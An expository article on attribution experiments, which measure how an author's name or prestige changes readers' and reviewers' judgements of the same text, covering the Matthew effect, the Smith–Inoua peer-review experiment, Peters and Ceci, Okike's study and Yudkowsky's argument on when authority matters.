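# Attribution experiments: separating the quality of an argument from the prestige of its author

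## What an attribution experiment measures

In an attribution experiment, researchers show readers the same text under different author names, or under no name, and measure how much this changes their judgement of it. Because the text is the same, if one group of readers rates it higher than another, the displayed author is the likely cause. Researchers have run such experiments on journal reviewers, economists, voters and language models. The experiments can show that a name changed readers' judgement, but not whether readers were wrong to let it, since an author's record is sometimes good evidence about what the author writes.

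The idea goes back to an anecdote that the sociologist Robert K. Merton retold in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) about Lord Rayleigh, the British physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1904. A paper of Rayleigh's reached a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science without his name, which had either been left off or come loose. The committee rejected the paper as the work of "one of those curious persons called paradoxers", meaning a crank. When the members learned who had written it, they found that it had merits.

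Merton took the story from an article that quoted a 1924 biography of Rayleigh by his son, and the paper's title and date are not given. Even if the story is accurate, we can't separate the effect of Rayleigh's name from the effect of rereading, because the same committee judged the paper twice and people often find more in a text the second time. An attribution experiment has a different group read the same text with the name attached from the start.

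Merton used the story to illustrate what he named the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that everyone who has shall receive more. Eminent scientists get disproportionately more credit than little-known scientists for comparable contributions. His main evidence came from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. Merton thought the laureates' accounts of the pattern were more credible than its victims' would have been, because the laureates had benefited from it. He conceded that there was little evidence beyond "anecdote and heavily motivated gossip" on whether editors and referees judged manuscripts this way. Research on peer review often calls the same pattern status bias.

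### Why citations and acceptance rates cannot show it

The Matthew effect predicts that famous authors will collect more citations than unknown ones and that journals will accept more of their papers. We would expect the same if famous authors wrote better papers. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton made explicit that the contributions being compared have to be identical, or at least much the same.

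He gave an example that nearly meets it. The biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published two papers back to back in one journal issue. They had done all the work together and alternated the order of their names. The paper with Hubby's name first received about 310 citations, and the one with Lewontin's first received about 525. The two men attributed the difference to Lewontin's being better known among the population geneticists they wrote for. They may be right, but Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of applying it to natural populations, and geneticists might have cited the results more often whoever's name came first.

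Status also improves a scientist's later work by attracting money and gifted students, as Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) point out in *Matthew*. To exclude this effect, they studied scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, had appointed as investigators, and counted citations only to articles published before the appointment, which it could not have improved. They matched each article with one from the same journal and time, with the same early citation pattern, by a scientist who had not received the appointment. According to MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, the appointment raised citations by 12 percent across 3,636 such pairs, and by nearly twice as much for papers in lower-profile journals. When Azoulay and colleagues controlled for the quality of the scientist but not of the article, the effect looked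 considerably larger.

Citation data seldom come closer than that, but the paired papers are still different papers. A citation also depends on finding and reading a paper as well as thinking well of it, so the honour may have brought in more readers without raising anyone's opinion. Merton cited a survey in which the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read.

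Races between laboratories also allow a comparison of nearly matching work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that structural biology teams that lost such races received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners. Reputation also affects how credit is divided between teams with near-identical results, according to *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026). But one team in each race published first, which itself earns credit.

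*What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) explains why more statistical controls would not fix the archival approach. Names should matter most where quality is hardest to judge, which is also where an outside researcher is least able to measure quality and adjust for it. The paper instead leaves the author's status unchanged and varies only what readers can see of it.

### Source effects and argument effects

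Let $Y_i(t, s)$ be the judgement that reader $i$ would give of text $t$ if it appeared with source $s$, such as a rating from 0 to 100 or a vote to reject. This notation follows *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012), which extended potential-outcomes notation to experiments with several factors. Every reader has one such value for each combination of text and source, but the experimenter observes only one of them. A second reading would not supply the others, because by then the reader has an opinion, as Rayleigh's committee did. An experiment therefore cannot measure the effect of a name on one particular reader, but it can estimate the average judgement over readers, $\bar{Y}(t, s)$. The terms below are differences between such averages.

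- Source effect on text $t$: $\bar{Y}(t, \text{famous}) - \bar{Y}(t, \text{unknown})$
- Gain of the famous name: $\bar{Y}(t, \text{famous}) - \bar{Y}(t, \text{none})$
- Penalty of the unknown name: $\bar{Y}(t, \text{none}) - \bar{Y}(t, \text{unknown})$
- Argument effect under source $s$: $\bar{Y}(\text{strong}, s) - \bar{Y}(\text{weak}, s)$
- Interaction: the source effect on the strong text minus the source effect on the weak text

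The gain and the penalty add up to the source effect. To measure them separately, an experiment needs a no-name arm, a group of readers who see the text without an author's name.

An invented example shows how the pieces fit. Four groups of readers rate how convincing an argument is, from 0 to 100.

| | Famous name | Unknown name | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 70 | 60 | 10 |
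| Weak argument | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| Argument effect | 15 | 25 | Interaction: −10 |

The famous name adds 10 points to the strong argument's score and 20 to the weak one's, an average of 15. The strong argument scores 15 points higher than the weak one under the famous name and 25 higher under the unknown name, an average of 20. These readers therefore respond to both names and content, and somewhat more to content. The interaction of −10 means that the famous name helps the weak argument more than the strong one or, equivalently, that readers distinguish less sharply between good and bad arguments under the famous name. (Dasgupta and colleagues halve this difference and would report −5.) An experimenter who had tested only the strong argument would have found a source effect of 10 but could not have determined whether readers responded to the argument at all.

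Adding a no-name arm for the strong text, with a mean of 63, would split the 10-point gap between the famous and unknown names into a gain of 7 from the famous name and a penalty of 3 from the unknown one. If the no-name mean were 60 instead, the gain would be 10 and the penalty zero, so hiding names would remove the famous author's advantage without helping the unknown author.

An average source effect can also hide differences between readers. If a famous name raises the rating by 20 points for half the readers and lowers it by 20 points for the other half, who distrust celebrities, the average effect is zero even though the name changed every reader's rating.

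An author's name can suggest gender, nationality, an employer or a circle of friends as well as fame, so Simcoe and Waguespack treat their estimates as an upper limit on the effect of status. *Prestige over merit* (2025) separates hierarchical bias, in which evaluators as a group favour higher-status authors, from homophilic bias, in which they favour authors who resemble themselves. A comparison between one famous and one unknown author can reflect both biases.

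### Four designs and what can go wrong

Experimenters can swap the names on a text. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers the same finance manuscript under a Nobel laureate's name, a junior co-author's name or no name. Experimenters can also hide names, as in a 2017 trial at the computer science conference WSDM, where some reviewers saw who had written the papers and others reviewed the same papers without the names. They can cross names with argument strength, so that strong and weak versions of a text each appear under both kinds of source. This design fills all four cells of the table. Or they can use an accident, as Simcoe and Waguespack did with emails from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's protocols. Overloaded staff had often replaced authors' names in those emails with "et al".

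Journals call peer review single-anonymized when reviewers see the authors' names and double-anonymized when they do not. Older papers use the terms single-blind and double-blind.

Randomization makes the groups comparable. If a lottery decides which version each reader gets, the groups will on average have the same tastes, expertise and prior opinions, and the mean in each cell is an unbiased estimate of what all the participants would have said if they had all read that version. A well-known early study, published in 1982, had no such lottery. Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the prestigious affiliations with invented low-status ones, as *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts. Most of those that went through review again were rejected. But all the resubmitted articles carried invented affiliations, so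 the only comparison was with the original acceptance, and referees disagree so often that a second round might have gone badly under any affiliation. Studies that rely on names left out by accident also need to check that the groups are comparable. Simcoe and Waguespack argue that the missing names reflected the staff's workload and had nothing to do with the authors' ability or influence, and their estimates depend on that being true.

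The estimates also assume that one reader's judgement does not depend on which version other readers received. Readers break this assumption if they discuss the text with each other before rating it.

Self-selection can make the groups of readers differ even after random assignment. If the invitation shows the author's name, the harshest readers might decline whenever they don't recognize it. The remaining readers would be milder, so the unknown author's mean in the example might rise from 60 to 63. The penalty would then vanish from the data although no reader had changed their mind. Huber and colleagues dealt with this by leaving the name off some reviewers' invitations and showing it only on the manuscript.

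Unblinding occurs when readers discover or correctly guess an author whom the experimenter meant to hide. Suppose the famous author did write the strong text, and three in ten readers in the no-name arm find this out and rate it as they would have under the famous name. The no-name mean rises from 63 to 65.1, so the gain appears to be 4.9 instead of 7, and the penalty 5.1 instead of 3. The total is still 10, but part of the famous name's effect is now wrongly attributed to the unknown name. Huber and colleagues kept their manuscript off the internet until they had all their reviews, so a search for the title would turn up nothing. In the internet standards case, anyone could find the missing names on the front page of the proposal, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

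A manipulation check is a question that tests whether readers noticed what the experimenter varied, such as the author's name or the quality of the evidence. Without one, a source effect of zero could mean either that the name didn't influence readers or that they didn't notice it. The question should come after the rating, since asking earlier draws attention to the name. Excluding readers who fail the check is also risky. A famous name is easier to remember than an unknown one, so the readers who pass will differ between the groups, which reintroduces self-selection.

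### Readers of AI safety arguments

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Much of the debate takes place outside journals, on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI; the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work on getting AI systems to pursue their designers' goals; the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site; and arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The three forums show each post's author and its karma, a running total of other users' votes. Comments and users have karma totals too. Readers can therefore see who wrote an argument and how others received it before reading it. Many of the arguments concern systems that do not exist yet, so readers often cannot check a conclusion against observation, and Azoulay and colleagues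 found that status counts for more under that kind of uncertainty. Critics sometimes accuse these readers of following prominent names, but the readers can answer that those people became prominent by making good arguments. Higher karma for well-known authors would fit both accounts, for the same reason that citation counts do.

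## When an author's name is good evidence

If people become prominent by making good arguments, readers can learn something about a text from a prominent name before they read it. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the founder of LessWrong, argued that the name should count for very little once a reader understands the argument.

He imagines a man called Arthur hearing surprising claims from four people. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each make a claim about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie each make a claim about physics and give the best argument they can. David's argument is detailed and has references, while Ernie's depends on several leaps of faith. Arthur again gives David's claim 90% and Ernie's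 10%.

Arthur then gets the information he lacked. Barry and Charles write equally good, full technical cases with references that check out, and David and Ernie turn out to have about the same credentials. Barry's lead over Charles should now almost disappear, because credentials hardly matter to someone who knows the arguments. David should keep his lead over Ernie, because arguments still matter to someone who knows the speakers' credentials.

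Yudkowsky explains the difference with a causal chain:

truth → argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts believe the claims because they have seen those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore evidence for a claim only because it suggests that a good argument exists. A reader who already has the argument learns nothing more from the expert's belief:

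$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument}, \text{expert}) = P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument})$$

This is called screening off. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night.

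### What the argument assumes

The equation holds only if the reader knows the argument fully. Arthur must be able to follow the technical steps, because otherwise they are "just impressive noises" and he has to trust the speaker. The argument must also include everything that convinced the expert. If the expert has further evidence, the expert's belief is still evidence of the truth even after the reader knows the argument.

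Yudkowsky concedes that readers never quite meet this condition. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence someone considered doesn't reveal what they missed. Judging a step in an argument can also take intuition built up over decades. He therefore thinks it legitimate to believe a statement about Bayesian probability slightly more if it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it comes from him. He adds that this advantage is small and that a stronger argument easily outweighs it, citing an error he once found in one of Jaynes's books.

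One commenter on the essay, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin, wrote that in practice people rarely present full technical cases to audiences who can follow them, and that the arguments they do present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people tend to trust authority too much when they can partly evaluate the arguments. Another commenter, writing 17 years later, thought people now often make the opposite error, because popular cranks debate well and their audiences overestimate their own understanding.

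A different commenter objected that Yudkowsky had asserted the asymmetry without deriving it. Yudkowsky assumes that evidence causes experts to believe things. Someone who thought that authority decides what counts as evidence, as the commenter believed medieval scholars did, could reverse this causal chain and conclude that authority screens off argument. The objection is logically correct, because the equation follows from the chain, which is a premise. But another commenter gave good grounds for the premise by pointing out that experts often change their beliefs when the evidence changes, while the evidence never changes because experts have changed their beliefs. The premise is weaker for experts who adopt their colleagues' opinions.

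### How much a name should count after checking

Suppose 10% of a well-known author's arguments and 30% of an unknown author's contain a serious flaw. A reader who checks an argument catches a flaw 60% of the time and never sees one that isn't there. Out of 100 arguments by the well-known author, 10 are flawed and the reader catches 6 of them. That leaves 94 that look sound, of which 4 are flawed, or about 4%. Out of 100 arguments by the unknown author, 30 are flawed and the reader catches 18 of them. That leaves 82 that look sound, of which 12 are flawed, or about 15%.

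In general, if a fraction $f$ of an author's arguments are flawed and the reader catches a fraction $c$ of the flaws, the chance that an argument which looks sound is flawed is

$$\frac{f(1-c)}{1-fc}$$

| Share of flaws the reader catches | Well-known author | Unknown author | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 60% | 4.3% | 14.6% | about 10 points |
| 90% | 1.1% | 4.1% | about 3 points |
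| All | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

A careful reader should therefore show a source effect, which should shrink as the reader's checking improves and disappear only when checking is perfect. Even at 90%, the unknown author's argument is almost four times as likely to contain a flaw. The difference in percentage points is small because both risks are small, but it could matter to someone for whom a single mistake would have serious consequences.

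Once the reader finds a flaw, the name should stop mattering, so a famous name should help flawed arguments less than sound ones. If many such readers judge a sound argument, none finds a flaw and the source effect is about 10 points. With a flawed argument, 60% catch the flaw and ignore the name, which lowers the average effect to about 4 points. If a famous name instead helps flawed arguments more, there must be another explanation. For example, readers may check less carefully when they recognize the author, which can be a sensible way to save time.

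In practice, readers can only guess how often an author is wrong, and a famous author may be writing outside the field that earned them their reputation. Skilled writers may also make flaws harder to see. If the reader catches only 20% of the well-known author's flaws, the remaining risk for that author is about 8% instead of 4%. Readers may also misjudge their own ability. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes a high school student who finds every step of a proof convincing, until a mathematician glances at it and says it is invalid. The student should probably believe the mathematician, even without seeing the mistake.

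### What people do with sources and arguments

Critical thinking textbooks have traditionally listed appeals to authority among the fallacies, on the view that arguments should be judged on their content alone. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that even scholars in that tradition increasingly accept that such appeals are sometimes reasonable. Bayesian researchers, who treat beliefs as probabilities that people should revise by Bayes' theorem when they receive evidence, go further and count the source as evidence in a wide range of cases.

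Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, model someone who hears a report but is unsure whether its source is reliable. If $H$ is the claim, $E$ the report and $R$ the source's being reliable, then

$$P(E \mid H) = P(E \mid H, R)\,P(R) + P(E \mid H, \neg R)\,P(\neg R)$$

and the same holds with $\neg H$ in place of $H$. The ratio of $P(E \mid H)$ to $P(E \mid \neg H)$ determines how far the report should change the listener's belief. Because the source's reliability multiplies the strength of the evidence, the two interact.

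Suppose an unreliable source would give the report half the time whether or not the claim is true, and the listener starts at 50%. Weak evidence is a report that a reliable source would give 60% of the time if the claim were true and 40% if it were false. For strong evidence, the figures are 90% and 10%. If the source is 90% likely to be reliable, weak evidence should raise the listener's belief to 59% and strong evidence to 86%. If the source is only 60% likely to be reliable, the figures are 56% and 74%. The source effect is therefore 3 percentage points for weak evidence and 12 for strong evidence.

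So the source matters more here when the evidence is better, while Yudkowsky argued that a good argument makes the source matter less. Both can hold because Arthur looked up the references himself, while the listener in this model has to take the source's word for the evidence. A single text can call for both kinds of judgement, since readers may be able to follow its reasoning but not check the experiments it reports.

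Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content in this way. They gave 97 school students short dialogues. In one, a character says that a drug is safe because he read, either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email, that one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. The students rated how convinced the other character should be. Ratings were higher when the source was more reliable and when there was more evidence, and especially high when both were true, as the model predicts.

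In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated how strongly they believed that an energy drink would give them energy, before and after reading a message from a consumer watchdog or a spam email. The source made no significant difference when the message was strong, with test results and figures, but a clear difference when it was weaker and based on endorsements by athletes. The strong message seems to screen off the source, even though the students couldn't check the test results and a spam email is a poor reason to believe that the tests took place. With only 20 students in each group, the experiment also couldn't rule out a modest source effect. Hahn and colleagues consider the result compatible with their model, because beliefs that are already strong have less room to rise. But a model that allows the source effect to grow or shrink with the strength of the evidence is hard to refute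 unless it makes exact numerical predictions.

*The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) divides reliability into expertise and trustworthiness. In its model, experts tend to have accurate beliefs and trustworthy people report what they believe. In two experiments, people's ratings of expert-endorsed claims broadly matched the model's predictions. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) replaces trustworthiness with bias, since a politician who defends every policy of their own party will sometimes be right. The more biased a source is towards a claim, the less its endorsement should count. Both teams asked participants what a character in a dialogue ought to believe. Their answers show what people consider reasonable, which may differ from what persuades them.

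*The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reports the closest test of screening off. In its largest experiment, 959 people read claims by experts or novices, with or without a short explanation. In one example, either a senior researcher in global health or a high school student claimed that the Black Death subsided mostly through quarantines. The explanation, when included, described how people had avoided infection.

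| Mean confidence in the claim, out of 100 | Novice | Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 49 | 65 | 16 |
| Explanation | 60 | 70 | 10 |

The explanation reduced the source effect by more than a third but did not remove it. This is roughly what we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument and his concessions, since a few sentences about quarantines are far from a full historical case. We can't tell whether 10 points was the right amount of remaining deference, because nobody knows how often such experts and novices are wrong. Explanations also made people rate the speaker as more reliable. This is reasonable too, because a good argument by an unknown author gives readers reason to expect fewer flaws in the author's other work.

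### Three kinds of deference

Readers may rate a text higher under a famous name for any of three reasons. Reasonable deference means giving the name as much weight as the author's record justifies, given how well the reader can check the text. With the flaw rates above, a reader who catches 60% of flaws should rate the text about 10 points higher under the famous name. Overweighted deference means treating the name as stronger evidence than it is. A reader who checks equally well but rates the text 25 points higher is overweighting the name, since even a reader who checked nothing should add only 20. Liking for status as such means preferring a text because its author is prominent, whether or not prominent authors are more often right. Such a reader may want to agree with admired people or be seen agreeing with them.

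A source effect of 10 points could come from reasonable deference to an author's record, from giving that record too much weight, from a liking for status, or from a mixture of these. To separate deference from a liking for status, an experiment could give readers convincing evidence that both authors' arguments are flawed equally often. Both kinds of deference should then disappear, while a liking for status would remain. Better checking of the arguments should also reduce reasonable deference, but need not affect a liking for status. Outside such experiments, later citations can help show whether deference was reasonable, and researchers have tested economists for biased updating.

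### When reasonable deference misleads a community

Suppose five people say they find an argument convincing, and each is twice as likely to say so if the argument is sound as if it is flawed. If they judged independently, an observer who started at even odds should now put the odds that it is sound at 32 to 1, or 97%. But if four of them relied on the fifth, only one person has judged the argument, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. The four were reasonable to rely on the fifth person's opinion, because it was good evidence. The error is made by others who count the five opinions as independent, and it gets worse if the fifth person takes the other four's agreement as confirmation.

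People who never consult each other can still depend on a common source. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, asked 100 participants to imagine three experts who each confidently made the same prediction, such as economists predicting a stock market crash within six months. As more economists predicted the crash, participants judged them more reliable. Participants lowered these estimates when they learned that all three had studied at the same school and used the same models. They could make this correction because the experimenters told them about the shared background, but people in a real community often have no record of who persuaded whom.

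Deference also reduces the number of people who check. If ten readers each had an independent 60% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 1 in 10,000. If nine trust the author and only one checks, the chance of missing it is 40%. Real readers tend to miss the same flaws, so the first figure is too optimistic, but ten readers would still usually catch more flaws than one reader would. Each of the nine may have been right to save the time, given the author's record. Communities can limit the damage if people say how much of their confidence comes from their own checking and how much from trust in someone else.

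## The same manuscript under a famous, an unknown or no name

Huber and colleagues found that authors' names made a large difference to peer review at a working journal. They used a finance manuscript by a Nobel laureate and a junior co-author. Reviewers might be expected to depend less on the author's name than readers who only skim, because editors ask them to read a paper closely and look for flaws.

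### A paper with two true authors

An experimenter who puts a famous name on a text usually has to lie about who wrote it. Huber and colleagues avoided this by using a manuscript that really had two authors. Vernon Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, and by the end of 2021 his work had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate, had 42 citations. When the researchers gave reviewers a name, they gave only one and called that person the "corresponding author", the one who deals with the journal. This was true of either man and didn't rule out other authors. Some journals already name only the corresponding author when they invite reviewers. The method would suit any jointly written text, including an essay on AI safety.

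Smith and Inoua both worked at the Economic Science Institute at Chapman University. Earlier studies had found that affiliations influence reviewers, but because these two men shared one, it couldn't explain any difference in how reviewers responded to their names.

### Separating the invitation from the evaluation

The paper was submitted to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, whose co-editor-in-chief, Stefan Palan, was one of the experimenters. He invited 3,299 researchers who had recently published in finance journals and offered them the journal's usual $50 for a timely review. The team randomized by institution instead of by individual, so colleagues would all see the same version and could not discover the experiment by comparing what they had received.

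The experiment had five conditions. In three, the invitation gave the title and abstract but no author, and the manuscript carried Inoua's name, Smith's name or no name. These reviewers had all agreed to read the paper on the same information, so the name could not have influenced who agreed. In the other two conditions, the invitation named Inoua or Smith, and the manuscript carried the same name. Comparing how people responded to the different invitations shows whether a name makes them more willing to review, and comparing the verdicts of reviewers who received an anonymous invitation shows whether the name on the manuscript changes their judgment.

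Of the researchers invited, 2,611 replied, 821 accepted and 534 sent a report. The clean comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author. These reviewers could still drop out after seeing the manuscript, but the name on it does not appear to have affected whether they did. Among those who had agreed to take part, 77% submitted a report on the version with Inoua's name, 78% on the version with no name and 79% on the version with Smith's.

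### What the reviewers recommended

| Name in invitation | Name on manuscript | Reports | Reject | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| None | Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% | 18% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% | 51% |

When the invitation was anonymous, Inoua's name raised the rejection rate by 17 percentage points compared with no name, and Smith's name lowered it by 26. Of the 102 reviewers who saw Smith's name, 21 would have accepted the paper as it stood, compared with 2 of the 110 who saw no name. The table comes from the working paper, and Huber and colleagues' later article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has the same rejection rates for the clean comparison.

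With about 100 reports in each group, the penalty and the gain each have a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Both are probably real, but the rejection rates are too imprecise for us to be confident that the gain was larger. For favourable recommendations, the gain was 35 points and the penalty was 14. That penalty could not have exceeded 24 points, because only 24% of reviewers favoured the paper without a name.

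A rejection matters a great deal at this journal because it publishes 93% of the manuscripts it returns for revision after the first round. Its reviewers have historically recommended rejection 36% of the time. They recommended it more often than that for this paper when it had no name on it, and much less often when it had Smith's.

A moderate change in reviewers' opinion of the paper could produce the difference of 43 percentage points in rejection rates between the two names. Each reviewer either recommends rejection or doesn't, so when opinion is almost evenly split, a moderate change can alter many recommendations. Suppose each reviewer privately scores the paper out of 100 and recommends rejection below 50, and that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. Average scores of about 44 under Inoua's name, 51 with no name and 61 under Smith's would then produce the three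 rejection rates. The difference of 17 points between the average scores under the two names is still large, since it is more than one standard deviation of the reviewers' scores.

Reviewers also rated six statements about the paper, for example that its information was new or that the data supported its conclusions. All six ratings were higher under Smith's name than with no name. Inoua's name significantly lowered three of them, including the rating for whether the figures and tables were appropriate.

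These ratings are some of the study's best evidence about why the name mattered. The rating for organization rose under Smith's name too. An author's record is a sensible guide to things reviewers can't check, such as how carefully someone ran a simulation, but it should hardly matter for organization, which they can judge from the paper itself. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone raises their ratings on every specific point. Some reviewers may instead have reached their verdict first and then filled in the form to match.

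### Who agrees to review

Smith's name also made people more willing to review. Among the researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The increase for Smith is statistically clear, but the small decrease for Inoua could easily be due to chance.

Among reviewers who knew from the invitation that Inoua was the author, 52% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who first saw his name on the manuscript. The rate with no name was 48%, so Inoua's penalty shrinks from 17 points to about 4 when the invitation names him. The 4-point difference is not statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. For Smith, it made no significant difference whether reviewers learned his name from the invitation or from the manuscript.

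Huber and colleagues attribute the milder verdicts to self-selection, but harsh reviewers declining the invitation can't explain the whole difference. The acceptance rate fell only from 30.7% to 28.5% when the invitation named Inoua. Even if all the reviewers lost would have recommended rejection, the rejection rate would have fallen only from 65% to about 63%. For self-selection to explain the fall to 52%, Inoua's name would also have had to attract milder reviewers who would have declined an anonymous invitation, perhaps because they like to help junior researchers. Part of the difference may also be luck, since a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Some reviewers may also react worse to an unfamiliar name when they first see it on the title page.

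At a journal whose invitations name the author, the relevant rejection rates are 52% for Inoua and 19% for Smith. Hiding names would bring both to about 48%, which would remove Smith's large advantage but help Inoua little. Huber and colleagues call hiding names from reviewers a minimum requirement for unbiased review. Their data give stronger evidence that it would remove the famous author's advantage than that it would help the unknown one.

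### Whether the reviewers were wrong

Christian König-Kersting, one of the experimenters, argued that reviewers should judge the same work alike whoever wrote it, according to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*. The experiment can't establish that they should. Boudreau, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026), points out that reviewers never observe a paper's true quality and may sensibly use the author's reputation to help predict it. He concludes that experiments with hidden names show that names change verdicts, but can't separate favouritism from reasonable inference, or from a change in how closely reviewers read the paper.

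To judge the reviewers, we would need an independent measure of how good the paper was. The reviewers who saw Smith's name were too generous if it deserved rejection, and those who saw Inoua's were too harsh if it deserved publication. We can't assume that the reviewers who saw no name were right, because they had less evidence than the others. The paper's fate was still unknown when the news report appeared, because Smith and Inoua were revising it for publication. The journal's decision couldn't have served as a benchmark anyway, because Palan combined the comments from all five conditions into a single decision letter.

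The joint-author method complicates the result because each name was accurate but left out the co-author. A reviewer who reasons well from Inoua's record will expect different things of the paper than one who reasons well from Smith's, and their expectations should converge once they learn that both men wrote it. Some of the 43-point difference may therefore come from sensible people working with incomplete information.

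Self-interest is a less likely explanation. The reports were anonymous, so nobody could win Smith's favour by writing a kind report, and few of the reviewers are likely to have known him personally. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the effect either. If established researchers are better at checking a paper, a name should influence them less. Huber and colleagues found no sign that much-cited reviewers reacted to the names differently from little-cited ones, although citations are only a rough guide to how well someone checks a paper.

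All the reports concern one manuscript, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. The manuscript was a theoretical paper that criticized standard finance theory and proposed a different approach. Reviewers may accept that kind of ambition more readily from a laureate than from a newcomer, and a routine data analysis might have produced a smaller effect. Trials with many real submissions can cover more kinds of paper, but they have far fewer reviewers for each one. Huber and colleagues also did not test a weaker version of the manuscript, so they could not compare the effect of the argument's quality with the effect of the author's name.

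The contrast in fame between Smith and Inoua was also extreme. Smith had almost 1,300 times as many citations, and an author who is merely well known might gain much less from their name. Huber and colleagues also acknowledge that discrimination by skin colour could have contributed to the result, since Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned.

Finally, the reviewers knew that they were taking part in a study of peer review, though not what it was testing. Data protection law and university rules required their consent, which the researchers asked for after reviewers had accepted the invitation and before they saw the manuscript. About 81% agreed, with no significant difference between conditions. Nobody has shown that people try harder to be fair when they know researchers will study their reviews, but if they do, the effect in everyday reviewing would be larger than the one measured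 here.

### Published papers under invented names

The best-known earlier attempt is Peters and Ceci's resubmission of twelve published psychology papers, which Boudreau describes in detail. Each paper had appeared 18 to 32 months earlier and had at least one author from a top-ten psychology department. Peters and Ceci kept the scientific content but invented new author names and institutions, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". The journals recognized three papers. They reviewed the other nine and rejected eight, with 16 of the 18 referees recommending rejection.

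This caused an uproar among psychologists, but it is weaker evidence that the names mattered than it seems. The journals rejected about 80% of all submissions. If each of the nine papers had faced that same risk again regardless of the name on it, there would have been a 44% chance of at least eight rejections. We would expect papers that had already passed review once to do better than the average submission, so the result is still uncomfortable for the journals.

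To separate the effect of low status from ordinary disagreement among referees, Peters and Ceci would have needed a control group of the same papers, resubmitted at the same time under equally unfamiliar names at prestigious universities. If the journals had rejected most of those as well, the low-status affiliations could not have been the reason. Peters and Ceci also planned to submit rejected manuscripts under the names of well-known authors, but they had to stop after editors discovered the resubmissions and institutions intervened. If the journals had accepted most of those manuscripts, the result would have been hard to explain by luck, given their high rejection rates.

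Other things had changed along with the names. The field had moved on since the authors first submitted the papers, so the references and framing may have looked dated. Some referees may have suspected they had seen a paper before and recommended rejection without saying why. The invented institutions didn't sound like universities, so a referee might reasonably have wondered what training and resources the authors had. Huber and colleagues avoided these problems by sending referees one new manuscript over the same period, with a real affiliation that never changed.

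### A fabricated manuscript with planted errors

Kanu Okike, a physician in Honolulu, and colleagues ran a randomized experiment at the journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* in 2014 and 2015. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) summarizes the results. The team made up a manuscript and sent it to reviewers either without names or under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, both from prominent institutions. According to The Publication Plan's *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (2016), reviewers had learned beforehand that a study would take place during the coming year and could opt out, but they did not know it was under way when they reviewed the manuscript. The experiment therefore helps address the worry that Huber's reviewers behaved unusually because they knew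 about the study.

Of the 119 reviewers who sent in a report, 62 saw the names and 57 did not. Among those who saw them, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of the others. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be from about 4 to 34 percentage points. Okike told Retraction Watch (*Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities*, 2016) that reviewers who saw the names also gave ratings about one point higher on a ten-point scale, a significant difference in seven of eight categories.

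Okike's team never used an unknown author's name, so they could measure the gain from a famous name but not the penalty for an obscure one. They also couldn't rule out other causes of the gain. Hiding the authors might make reviewers stricter whoever the authors are, or seeing any name might make them kinder. Huber's experiment offers some evidence against both explanations, because reviewers who saw Inoua's name were harsher than those who saw none.

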